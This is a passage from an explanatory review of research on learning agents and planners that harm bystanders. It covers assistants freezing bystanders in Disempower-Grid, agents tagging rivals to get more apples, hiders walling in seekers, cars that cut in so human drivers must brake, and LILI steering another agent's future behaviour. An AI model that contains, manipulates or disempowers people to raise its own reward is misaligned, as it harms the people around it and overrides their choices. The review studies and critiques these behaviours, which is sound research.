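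The same objection applies to the maze. If the robot's reward ignores the cook's position, the thirty squares where she might be standing are equivalent, and the robot gains nothing by holding her still unless she gets in its way. But the case at issue is a bystander who does get in the way. The corridor robot had a single, ordinary reward function, and its best policy was to lock the bystander in. Thorstad argues against inferring a worldwide catastrophe, and the argument does not rule out a machine that shuts a person in a room.

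Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that disempowering people may reduce an agent's own options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. In the maze, A's POWER was highest where H's was low, but H had nothing to offer A. A person who can open doors, answer questions or help in other ways is more useful to a robot when she is free to move.

### A measure of what the bystander loses

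Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, moved from the value of positions to the behaviour of trained agents. Their assistant helps one user while a bystander pursues a goal of its own in the same space. An assistant often won't know what a bystander is trying to do, so they looked for a measure of harm that doesn't require knowing it. They chose empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions determine its future states:

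E(s) = I(A₀, …, A_{H−1}; S_H | S₀ = s)

Here H is the number of steps, A₀ to A_{H−1} are the agent's actions over those steps, and S_H is the final state. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions tells us about the final state. Suppose a bystander picks one of four moves at random, and each move leads to a different square. Knowing her move then tells us which of four equally likely squares she reaches, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the moves, so that she stays where she is, the three possible outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and her empowerment is 1.5 bits. If she is frozen, all four moves have the same result and her empowerment is zero.

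Simply counting the squares she might end up in would miss some losses of this kind. For example, a person in a locked wheelchair who is pushed around by others may visit every room in the building without having any say in where they go.

The discounted sum of the bystander's empowerment over an episode is J_B(π), where π is the assistant's policy. Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment as the shortfall against a reference assistant:

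D = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π)

If D is above zero, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander. In the experiments, the reference assistant chooses its actions at random.

They also prove a theorem about when this happens. Some actions, compared with the reference, raise the user's present and future empowerment while lowering the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference does, summed over the states it visits. If η × δ is larger than the bystander's total gain from everything else, D is positive. For example, five extra actions that each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.4 bits add up to a loss of 2 bits, so the bystander ends up worse off unless it gains at least 2 bits elsewhere.

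This is close to bookkeeping, and an engineer can't use it to predict from a floor plan how many such actions an assistant will take. It does show that the harm depends on the policy, since an assistant that never blocks anybody does no damage, even in a room where it has many chances to.

### Four hundred layouts

Yang and colleagues call their test suite Disempower-Grid. Each world is a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each use a fixed rule to plan a path to a goal square. Whoever reaches a goal gets a point and a new goal elsewhere.

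The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. One kind had a body and could only push boxes, and another could also pull them. A third had no body and could move any box from anywhere. The fourth could also freeze the bystander for three steps at a time.

They trained assistants with two objectives. Under empowerment maximisation, the assistant's reward is the user's empowerment, and it knows nobody's goal. Under goal inference, it infers where the user is going and earns reward for helping the user get there. Neither reward includes the bystander. These are the shares of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander:

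| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box remotely | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a large difference for the two assistants without bodies, but no significant difference for the two with bodies. Harm did not increase steadily with the assistant's abilities. Under empowerment maximisation, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant gained control of every box. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to free the user is less likely to pick one that happens to hurt the bystander.

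Most of the rates in the table are weaker evidence than they look for the paper's conclusion that disempowerment is a general phenomenon. The definition counts any loss, however small. If the rates follow the definition, an assistant that changed the bystander's empowerment slightly, up or down at random, would disempower it in about half the layouts. With 100 layouts, chance alone would usually give a rate between 40% and 60%. Four of the eight rates fall inside that range, and a fifth, 61%, is just outside it. At the rates of 27% and 31%, most bystanders did no worse than they would have with a random assistant. Only the 96% rate is clear evidence that training worked against the bystander.

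Yang and colleagues watched episodes from the layouts with the most disempowerment. The assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal and could not pull them back. It then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach it. This happened under empowerment maximisation but not under goal inference, presumably because an assistant that knows where the user is going can help more by doing something else.

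The assistant that could also pull boxes moved some from the sides of the grid to form a narrow gap. It stayed in the gap until the user came that way. The results varied a lot between training runs, so not every assistant learned to build this bottleneck.

In the layout where the assistant could move boxes remotely, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant left the box in place because the user's goal never appeared in that corner, so moving it would have gained the assistant nothing. The assistant that could freeze people did so whenever the bystander tried to move while the user was nearby.

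Freezing is the clearest case of containment among these. The assistant on the goal square and the one in the gap restrict the bystander by where they stand, but the bystander's loss may only be a by-product of a position that suits the user. The trapped bystander suffers from a lack of help.

### Why one objective led to freezing

Under goal inference, adding the freeze action raised the rate from 58% to 96%, while under empowerment maximisation the rate went from 31% to 27%. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that the results differ because an assistant trying to get the user to a particular square does better if nobody wanders across the route, so the bystander's movements are noise that it can remove by freezing the bystander.

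Empowerment maximisation rewards the assistant differently. The program estimates the user's empowerment by repeatedly simulating the next three steps with everyone else moving at random. Where the real bystander is heading does not affect this estimate, so stopping the bystander gains the assistant little. If this explanation is right, the assistant interferes with the bystander less often because the program uses a crude model of the bystander's movement, and the lower rate is not evidence that the assistant is more considerate.

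Nobody has tested the hypothesis directly. A test could replace the random movements in the simulation with the bystander's actual path-planning rule. If the assistant then began to freeze the bystander, that would support the hypothesis and suggest that the low rate was an artifact of the estimation method.

### Worse off than with a random assistant

Every figure in the table is a comparison with an assistant that acts at random, which Yang and colleagues describe as "no assistance". But a random assistant still pushes boxes around, and sometimes freezes the bystander if it can.

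This matters for the bystander in the corner, because an assistant that moves boxes at random may shift the trapping box by luck. The trained assistant leaves the box alone, so it counts as disempowering the bystander. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, it would have caused no loss. Yang and colleagues call this a case of omission. Many people would judge a robot that fails to free a stranger differently from one that locks her in, and a rate that counts both cannot show how common the second is.

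With the freeze action, the error is in the opposite direction. The random assistant now sometimes freezes the bystander, so a trained assistant that never freezes anybody will look good by comparison. That might explain part of the 27% without reference to how the reward models the bystander. It also makes the 96% more serious, because those assistants treated the bystander worse than an assistant that froze it at random.

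The generating program puts the user in a spot with few exits, places boxes right beside it, and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's path, so the user starts nearly trapped while the bystander has a clear route. In a world of 25 squares, any box that the assistant moves away from the user may well end up closer to the bystander. Rates from these rooms may not carry over to rooms in which nobody starts out hemmed in.

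Finally, the estimate of empowerment looks at the effect of one action, followed by random movement from everyone, including the assistant. It registers a box or a freeze that is already in place, but not what the trained assistant is about to do. A bystander standing in an open doorway scores as free even if the assistant will push a box into the doorway on the next step. The loss will show up once the box is there, but the threat never does. (Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's reward reduced disempowerment in further tests, at the user's expense.)

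### Tagging a rival to get more apples

The bystanders so far have followed fixed rules and have not wanted anything the agent was trying to collect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied two agents that both learn and want the same apples in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In the game, Gathering, an apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while, but the hits themselves don't change either agent's score.

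Tagging a rival benefits the tagger only by leaving it more apples. Suppose two apples grow every ten steps, and two agents pick them all and get half each. An agent that spends ten steps aiming gives up one apple. If its rival then disappears for 25 steps, the agent collects the 2.5 apples the rival would have picked, as well as its own. Tagging is therefore worthwhile if the rival stays away for more than ten steps. But if apples grow faster than the two agents can pick them, removing the rival gains the tagger nothing.

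After 40 million steps of training, the agents used the beam often when apples were scarce or when a tagged agent stayed out for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful or tagged agents returned quickly. Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives future rewards more weight, learned to tag more readily. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the delay between the effort of aiming and the extra apples. When apples were very abundant, even these agents left each other alone.

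An agent has a second reason to tag when its rival also learns to tag. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent that meets an aggressive one never gets that time. In most of the settings that posed a dilemma, tagging was therefore the better choice whether or not the other agent tagged, although both would have collected more if neither had.

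Agents with larger neural networks also tagged more. Picking apples requires almost no attention to the other agent, but hitting a moving target is difficult, and the small networks were less able to learn it. In Wolfpack, a second game in which two hunters earn more by catching their prey together, the difficult skill is coordination, and agents with larger networks cooperated more. In both games, more capacity made agents better at whichever profitable behaviour was harder to learn, rather than more aggressive in general.

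### Keeping others out of a shared field

Apples always grow back in Gathering, but *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) made regrowth depend on how many apples remained nearby. A bare spot with more than four apples around it had a 10% chance of growing a new one at each step. The chance was 1% with one or two apples around it, and zero for the rest of the episode with none. Twelve agents shared the field, and each could fire a beam that removed another for 25 steps.

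At first the agents moved at random and picked whatever apples they came across. The beam did not benefit them, and they soon stopped using it. After about 900 episodes, they were so good at finding apples that they began stripping the field bare. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they moved at random.

From about episode 1,500, the agents learned that tagging a competitor when apples were very scarce left more for them. They then began tagging one another at higher and higher levels of abundance. The harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because some agents were always out of the game, which gave the apples time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam in a similar experiment, the agents often exhausted the field before the episode ended.

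Because containment raised the total harvest, it is hard to judge from group averages alone. To see who benefited, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to hold a small territory and drive the others out. It harvested sustainably there and collected more than any of the others, which usually depleted the rest of the map.

When all twelve agents had the beam, how unequal their results were depended on the layout of the field. On maps divided into rooms with a single entrance each, one agent could guard a room, and the first to learn how took a large share of the apples. Its advantage faded if the rooms were equally productive, but lasted if one room was richer than the others. No agent gained this advantage when the rooms had more entrances or the map had no walls. An engineer looking for places where a robot might learn to shut people out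 could start with rooms that have only one doorway.

Late in training, agents with a tagging policy did better than agents without one, no matter how many others tagged. The Nash equilibrium was therefore for everyone to tag, although the average return would have been highest if seven agents had not tagged.

### Hide-and-seek

In the apple games, an agent gains from another's loss only if it gets extra apples as a result. Hide-and-seek is zero-sum, so an agent may gain by restraining opponents even if they take nothing it could use. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated hiders and seekers in a walled space with boxes and ramps. At each step, every hider gets 1 point if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The seekers must stand still for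 the first 96 of the 240 steps while the hiders prepare.

The agents could also lock objects in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. They were not directly rewarded for using objects. For about the first 25 million episodes, the hiders mostly ran and the seekers chased them. Then the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and lock them. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders soon began dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Eventually the seekers found they could still climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box they were not using.

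The hiders first protected themselves, then learned to take away whatever their opponents could use against them. They added each restriction after their opponents found a way around the previous one, so an opponent that learns can drive an agent towards more thorough containment than a fixed opponent would. These strategies also required an enormous amount of practice and a varied training environment. When there was only one hider, starting positions were fixed and there were no walls, the agents never progressed to using ramps.

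The hiders restricted only objects in the main game, but in one variant they confined the seekers themselves. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 pellets of food across the floor. For each pellet the seekers collected, they earned 3 points and the hiders lost 3, and seeing or being seen no longer counted. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation period, when the seekers could not move, the hiders found them, pushed them into a corner and walled them in with two long boxes. While two hiders pushed, the third followed at a distance, then brought up a box once they had finished, without blocking the other two hiders' way out. The researchers called this behaviour "completely surprising".

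The trap is another strategy that only a far-sighted agent would use, because all the work takes place in the first 100 steps, before the seekers can eat anything. At the standard discount factor in these experiments, 0.998, a reward 100 steps away counts for 82% of its value, compared with less than 0.003% at a discount factor of 0.9.

Baker and colleagues also varied a penalty that the hiders received for going close to the outer walls, where the corner was. In the original version, the penalty applied only after the preparation period, and the trap appeared after about 70 billion samples of experience. Without the penalty, the trap appeared in half the time, and one hider stayed inside with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, learning took twice as long, but the hiders still trapped the seekers by keeping to the middle of the floor and pushing them into the corner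 with a long box.

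## Learning to use the way people react

The hiders in the food game did best by stopping the seekers from moving. But an agent sometimes gains more from a bystander who can still move, because she may do something that helps it. When her policy π_B(b|s,a) depends on the agent's action a, the agent can influence what she does through its choice of action, and any reward that follows from her reaction counts in favour of the action that provoked it. For example, the corridor robot kept driving because the bystander stepped aside. An agent can find such actions by trial and error, or compute them in advance from a model of how people react.

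### Planning through another driver's response

Self-driving cars can freeze in traffic much as robots do in crowds. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes how a car that plans only to stay out of people's way can be unable to merge on a highway or get stuck at a four-way stop. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner that also considers how another driver will respond to each action the car might take.

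The planner solves one optimisation inside another. Let u_C be a sequence of actions for the car and u_D a sequence for the driver, with total rewards R_C and R_D. The model assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as given and responds in whatever way is best for her:

u_D*(u_C) = the u_D that maximises R_D(u_C, u_D)

The car then chooses the plan that turns out best for itself once she has responded:

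u_C* = the u_C that maximises R_C(u_C, u_D*(u_C))

The car carries out the first action, observes what the driver does, and plans again. The learned part is the driver's reward, R_D, which the researchers estimated from people's driving in a simulator. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The car does not learn by trial and error.

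Suppose the car needs to move into a lane where another driver is slightly behind it. If the planner treats her speed as fixed, it predicts that cutting in will cause a crash, so the car waits and loses four seconds. If the planner predicts that she will brake, the car can cut in without losing any time. Braking delays her by two seconds. R_D includes that delay, but the planner uses R_D only to predict what she will do and gives the delay no weight of its own when choosing the car's action.

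The car that Sadigh and colleagues simulated merged in front of a driver to slow her down or to reach its own goal sooner. It also blocked two lanes so that she would move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres, which came from the optimisation, but the researchers had chosen some of the effects. According to *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018), they included the negative square of the driver's speed in the car's reward, so the reward rose as she slowed. Merging ahead to save time needs no such term, because a reward for the car's own progress is enough.

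In a user study, people drove in a simulator alongside the car. Sadigh and colleagues conclude that the car could bring about the changes it planned for, and Dragan reports that it earned significantly more reward than when the planner treated people as moving obstacles. The driver model was therefore accurate enough to be useful. But the car's reward doesn't measure how the drivers fared, and drivers in a simulator don't risk a real crash if they refuse to brake.

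Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, extended the planner to drivers whose style or attention it does not know. The car may inch forward at an intersection to see whether the other driver lets it through. Its reward for doing so includes what it learns about her, which Sadigh and colleagues write as

Entropy(b_t) − Entropy(b_{t+1}) + λ × r_goal

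Here b_t is the car's belief at time t about what kind of driver it has met, entropy measures how uncertain that belief is, and λ is the weight on the car's ordinary goal. If the car starts out thinking "attentive" and "distracted" are equally likely, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If the driver's reaction makes it 90% sure, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the probe adds 0.53 to the car's reward. The driver has had to deal with a car that moved partly to find out how she would react.

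In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020), the car does not merge if it senses that the other driver is distracted. This prevents crashes, but it also means that the car cuts in on drivers it can rely on to brake. The same formula would make it cut in on timid drivers more often, because they give way more reliably.

### Steering what someone will do next time

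A driver who meets the same car every day may change how she responds to it. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down for no apparent reason. The first time, a human driver slows down too, but the next time she drives around it. The paper's method, Learning and Influencing Latent Intent (LILI), learns how another agent changes between encounters and uses that pattern to its advantage.

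LILI assumes that the other agent keeps to one strategy, z, during an encounter, and may then switch to another depending on what happened. The learning agent never observes z. A neural network converts its record of the last encounter into eight numbers that stand for the next strategy. A second network has to use those numbers to predict the movements and rewards of the next encounter, so they come to represent whatever about the other agent affects the learner's own results. The policy chooses actions from the current state and these eight numbers, and training maximises

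Σ_i γ^i E[Σ_t R(s_t, z^i)]

where i counts encounters and t counts steps within one. Xie and colleagues compared this with a "no influence" version that models the other agent in the same way but maximises reward only in the current encounter. That amounts to setting the discount factor between encounters to zero.

In one task, the agent has 50 steps to approach a hidden target on a circle, and it loses more reward the further it is from the target. Before the next encounter, the target moves 0.2 radians around the circle, clockwise if the agent finished inside the circle and counterclockwise if it finished outside. A full lap would take about 31 encounters. The agent always starts off-centre, so some target positions are easier to reach.

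The no-influence agent went accurately to the target each time, regardless of where that would send the target next. The full version deliberately stopped short or went too far, so that the target moved back and forth near the agent's starting point. This made each encounter a little less accurate but kept all the journeys short. The full version earned more reward than the no-influence agent and almost as much as an agent that the researchers told where the target was. Xie and colleagues describe the target as trapped, although there are no walls around it. The agent keeps it in place by using the target's own rule for moving.

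In another experiment, two robot arms played air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the learning agent had last blocked, and the agent received a bonus for blocking on the left. Under the no-influence version, the striker aimed left, middle and right equally often. Under LILI, it aimed left 41% of the time, and the average reward per shot rose from 1.0 to 1.15. The striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so it could aim left at most half the time, and LILI achieved roughly half of the possible increase in left shots.

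The two versions performed equally well in the simulated driving tasks, where all the other car's strategies were equally good for the agent. An agent that knows how somebody will adapt will learn to influence them only if some of their reactions are better for it than others.

Xie and colleagues had meant to test LILI against people, but the policy was too brittle. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which often failed when a person's shot was imperfect. A version that did not try to influence its opponent blocked 29 of 40 shots by one expert player, compared with 18 for a learner that did not model its opponent. The experiments therefore show long-term steering only of machines that follow simple rules. A person might notice the pattern and stop cooperating.

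### A game of chicken at the crossing

People can also learn how a machine reacts. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) expect pedestrians to discover quickly that they can push in front of a robot that stops whenever something is in its path. A pedestrian in a hurry has a practical reason to do this, unlike the children in Osaka who kept blocking Robovie out of curiosity or for fun.

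The standard model is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose a pedestrian and a car are about to reach the same spot at the same moment. Waiting would delay either of them by three seconds, and both consider a collision as bad as losing 100 seconds.

| | Car goes | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | both lose 100 | pedestrian loses 0, car loses 3 |
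| **Pedestrian yields** | pedestrian loses 3, car loses 0 | both lose 3 |

The two agents that Reddi and Vinnicombe trained were in a similar game, and one of them ended up doing all the avoiding. If everyone knows that the car will always yield, the pedestrian loses nothing by going and three seconds by waiting, so she goes. If the car keeps going with probability p, and she considers a collision as bad as losing 100 seconds, she loses 100p seconds on average by stepping out, so waiting is better once p exceeds 3%. If she considers a collision as bad as losing a million seconds, waiting is better once p exceeds three in a million.

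One pedestrian delays the car by only three seconds, but another may step out before it can move. Suppose the car needs a clear gap of T seconds and people step out at random, at an average rate of λ per second, without ever holding back for the car. Its average wait is then

(e^{λT} − 1 − λT)/λ

If the car needs a four-second gap and one person arrives every ten seconds on average, it waits about one second. With one person per second it waits about 50 seconds, and with two per second about 25 minutes. If people arrive in a steady stream less than four seconds apart, the car never moves. This can happen even if nobody is hostile, as long as each person knows that the car will stop.

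A sensible human driver would stop too. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models jaywalking as a game in which the pedestrian moves first and the car then brakes or keeps going. We can solve this game by starting with the car's decision. With the numbers above, a driver who sees the pedestrian in time would rather lose three seconds than 100, so the pedestrian can safely step out. Most pedestrians still hesitate in front of human drivers, presumably because a driver may be tired, angry or looking at a phone. They have less reason to hesitate in front of a self-driving car the more reliably it detects them and stops.

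*Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) describes "sequential chicken", a version with many turns that Fox and colleagues proposed. As Soni and Fox explain, the pedestrian and the car each choose a slow or a fast step on every turn. Each turn is a game of chicken whose payoffs are the values of the games that could follow, so a computer can solve the whole approach backwards from the collision point. In the solution, each side's chance of yielding on a given turn rises towards one half as they get closer. Once one side yields and the other doesn't, both move fast for the rest of the encounter, and the side that didn't yield goes first.

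A car that followed this strategy would therefore accept a small risk of hitting somebody so that it could move. Soni and Fox suggest that it could threaten something milder instead, such as entering a pedestrian's personal space. A milder penalty only works if it is more likely. If a pedestrian disliked a close pass as much as losing ten seconds, the car would have to keep going 30% of the time to make waiting worthwhile for her.

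A test of the model used a small self-driving vehicle and 27 people, who each made 20 crossings. The vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to place one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them by a similar factor. A passenger held a switch that cut the motors when released. When the vehicle and pedestrian were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to real streets, because the experimenter changed the vehicle's starting position after each crossing to keep the contests close.

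People yielded more often as they approached the vehicle, in line with the model. But the model fitted best when a collision counted as no worse than a three-second delay. Soni and Fox suggest that participants were avoiding closeness as well as contact. Participants may also have trusted the passenger to stop the vehicle. The passenger did so three times, and each time the pedestrian admitted to testing the operator on purpose. All of them said they would have been less aggressive without this safety feature. Such stops were rare, at three in 540 crossings, but they are direct evidence that some people act more aggressively when they know a machine will stop.

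### Robotaxis become more assertive

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has made its cars less willing to give way. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, describes the aim as "confidently assertive" driving and calls it necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco. Ludwick says cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One pedestrian told the newspaper that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) reports abrupt lane changes, illegal U-turns and risky manoeuvres, and attributes them to the same change.

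The company chose to make the cars more assertive, so these reports are not evidence that the cars learned assertiveness on their own through reinforcement learning. Ludwick's explanation also doesn't show that pedestrians had been taking advantage of the older, more hesitant cars, since a hesitant car can hold up traffic even if nobody exploits it.

The cars' safety record is strong. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* also gives a 96% lower rate of injury-causing crashes at intersections. But crash statistics leave out people who avoid a crash by hurrying across or braking in time, and the burden falls on them when an assertive car relies on their reactions.

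### Charging the car for the inconvenience it causes

One way to make that cost matter to the car is to add it to the objective. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, used the same nested planning as Sadigh and colleagues, but with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. The courteous car minimises

C_self + λ × max(0, C_D − C_alt)

where C_self is the car's own cost, C_D is the other driver's cost under the car's plan, and C_alt is the lowest cost she could have had in some alternative situation. The weight λ sets how much her inconvenience counts. The maximum means that the car pays for making her worse off than in the alternative, but earns nothing for making her better off.

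In simulation, a selfish car cut in with a small gap and forced the driver behind to brake. As λ increased, the car left a larger gap, until that driver no longer had to brake. When she was driving faster, the courteous car merged behind her. At an intersection, it waited for her to pass before turning left.

The difficult part is choosing the alternative. Sun and colleagues considered three:

- the car is not there
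- the car does everything it can to help her
- the car keeps doing what it was already doing

All three alternatives gave the same result for the merges and the left turn, but not when the driver wanted to turn right into the path of a car coming from her left. Suppose she loses 4 if the car goes first, and the car loses 3 if she does. If the alternative is an absent or helpful car, she would have lost nothing, so going first adds 4λ to the car's loss, and it yields once λ exceeds 0.75. If the alternative is a car that carries on as before, she would have lost 4 anyway, so going first adds nothing to the car's loss. It then never lets her in, however large λ is, even though it still counts as "courteous" by definition. Sun and colleagues found the same reversal in their simulation.

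Under the third alternative, the car is entitled to keep doing whatever it was doing a moment ago. An agent trained over whole journeys might learn to speed up early, so that by the time the penalty applies, the bystander would have had to wait anyway. But comparing the car's behavior with what would happen if the car were absent sets a demanding standard, because the passenger also has somewhere to go.

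Sun and colleagues say they chose not to add the driver's whole cost to the car's because the car would then be penalized for costs it had not caused and might become too cautious. With the helpful-car alternative, however, the car behaves exactly as if they had added it. C_alt is then the lowest cost the driver could have, so C_D is never below it and the maximum has no effect. Subtracting C_alt takes the same amount off every plan, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

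*Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) measures inconvenience differently, as the square of the gap between the driver's speed and the speed limit. This is easier to compute, but it assumes that everyone would drive at the limit if nothing were in front of them. A driver who prefers to go slower therefore counts as inconvenienced even if the automated car has not affected her.

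Being courteous to one person can also mean inconveniencing another. In one scenario, the robot car needed to use the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle, and a third car was following it. The robot car was courteous only to the oncoming driver. With a high enough λ, it backed up to block the third car until the oncoming driver had passed. Sun and colleagues call this behavior collaborative but concede that it may be impractical on real roads.

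Sun and colleagues also tested whether human drivers behave as if they had a courtesy term. They fitted cost functions to 100 recorded lane changes on a California highway and used them to predict 53 others. The predictions were more accurate with the courtesy term. The version without it already penalised being near other cars, so caution does not fully explain the difference. A better formula for caution might still have predicted the lane changes as well as the courtesy term did. Matching human drivers would not settle how courteous a car should be, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that λ is difficult to set.

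### Coordination and taking advantage

A robot can use the same planning method for a person's benefit. Dragan describes robots that hand people objects, such as mugs. People tend to take a mug with whatever grip is most comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist their arm to put it on a shelf. The robot predicts this and holds the mug so that the comfortable grip also lets them shelve it without twisting. Like the merging car, the robot relies on the person's reaction, but its reward is the person's comfort.

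A driver who eases off to let somebody merge loses a second, and busy roads depend on such small concessions. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that a car optimising its own reward can implicitly "manipulate" the other driver. The word fits cutting in better than it fits backing up at an intersection. Backing up gives the other driver true and useful information, that the car is not about to go. Cutting in creates a danger that she can remove only by braking, so her braking doesn't mean that she agreed to the manoeuvre.

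People who meet the same car repeatedly can retaliate if it treats them badly, as the tit-for-tat player did. LILI weakens that protection by learning how people adapt. In Xie and colleagues' example, the car first builds up a driver's trust so that she will follow it, then slows her down near traffic or construction. The car does this for safety, but it could use the same technique to keep a lane clear for itself.

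*Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, aims to let robots influence people intentionally to make their interactions safer and more efficient. Traffic can become more efficient overall and still be unfair to one driver. If a self-driving car saves five seconds at each merge by delaying another driver by one, total delay falls, even if the same cautious commuter is delayed every morning.

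## How the simulated people in training shape what is learned

A car can learn to rely on other drivers braking only if the drivers it trains with brake. Trial-and-error training involves many collisions, so engineers nearly always run it among simulated people, and someone has to choose how those people behave. In the averaging formula, this choice is π_B, the bystander's policy. Changing π_B changes the problem the agent solves, just as changing the reward would.

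Suppose a robot can either drive straight at a pedestrian or take a detour that adds five seconds, and its reward treats a collision as 100 lost seconds. If the pedestrian steps aside with probability q, driving straight loses 100(1 − q) seconds on average, so it is the better choice when q is above 95%. A robot trained only with people who always step aside will drive straight, even if the collision penalty is raised to a million seconds, because the penalty never applies during training. If the people in training never step aside, the robot will take the detour every time, even around someone who would have made room.

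Most simulated people belong to one of five types:

| Simulated person | What an agent can learn from her | What it cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a script and ignores the agent | How to get past people without their help | That its own movements affect anyone |
| Moves at random | How to cope with sudden changes of direction | How people behave when they are going somewhere |
| Follows a script and reacts to the agent | Which of its actions make people give way | What happens when they don't |
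| Imitates recorded people | Habits that nobody thought to put in a script | How people respond to situations missing from the recordings |
| Learns alongside the agent | How to work with someone who adapts | The habits of people who did not train with it |

The way people are simulated in training can also hide an agent's incentive to interfere with a bystander. In Disempower-Grid, one kind of assistant gained little by freezing the bystander, possibly because everyone was modelled as moving at random.

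### Pedestrians who see the robot and pedestrians who do not

Chen and colleagues' simulator, CrowdNav, can make the robot visible or invisible to the simulated people. When the robot is invisible, the people still avoid one another but walk as though it were not there. To test how well the robot anticipated people without altering their paths, Chen and colleagues made it invisible and removed the penalty for coming close. ORCA, a method that relies on both parties dodging, reached the goal in 99% of runs when people could see the robot and 43% when they could not. The best learned robot always reached its goal, even when it was invisible.

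Later researchers made the robot invisible to the simulated people for a different reason. According to *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025), this prevents the robot from learning to force people to yield. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) gives a similar reason. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) calls the setting "ghost mode" and turns it off for the final tests, and *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) also makes the robot visible only in testing. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues kept their robot visible throughout. Their simulated pedestrians treated it as another ORCA walker, although it followed a learned policy.

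Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, trained robots in each setting and tested them in both. These are the success rates:

| | Trained with people who ignore the robot | Trained with people who react |
|---|---|---|
| Tested with people who ignore the robot | 96.9% | 50.5% |
| Tested with people who react | 99.9% | 99.1% |

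The robot trained with reactive people hit somebody in almost half its runs once people stopped reacting. Testing both robots only among reactive people would have shown hardly any difference between them.

Invisibility has drawbacks too. A robot that nobody sees gains nothing from signalling, so it could not have learned, as Siebinga and Abbink's robots did, to show which side it would take. It may also be penalised for stopping to let someone pass, because a simulated person who cannot see it may walk into it. It also takes long detours that real people may find unnecessary. *Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a reactive crowd, a robot trained with people who ignored it travelled 16.2 metres on average to reach its goal, compared with 10.7 metres for one trained with reactive people. Both succeeded in at least 99% of runs.

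One compromise is to train with both kinds of people. In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with a crowd in which most pedestrians respond to the robot. Each time the robot's success rate stays above a threshold, they lower the average probability that a pedestrian responds by a fixed step, until it reaches a minimum. The robot's return rose faster and varied less than when they fixed the difficulty from the start.

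Crowds can also vary in who is in them. *Attribute-Aware Crowd Generation* (2026) generates pedestrians with different attributes, including children. Training on these crowds reduced collisions for all four navigation methods tested. Even in crowds produced by another generator, one method's collision rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1% and its success rate rose from 93.8% to 96.6%. But two of the methods reached their goals less often in some tests. They also collided less, so they must have run out of time more often.

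### Estimating who will make room

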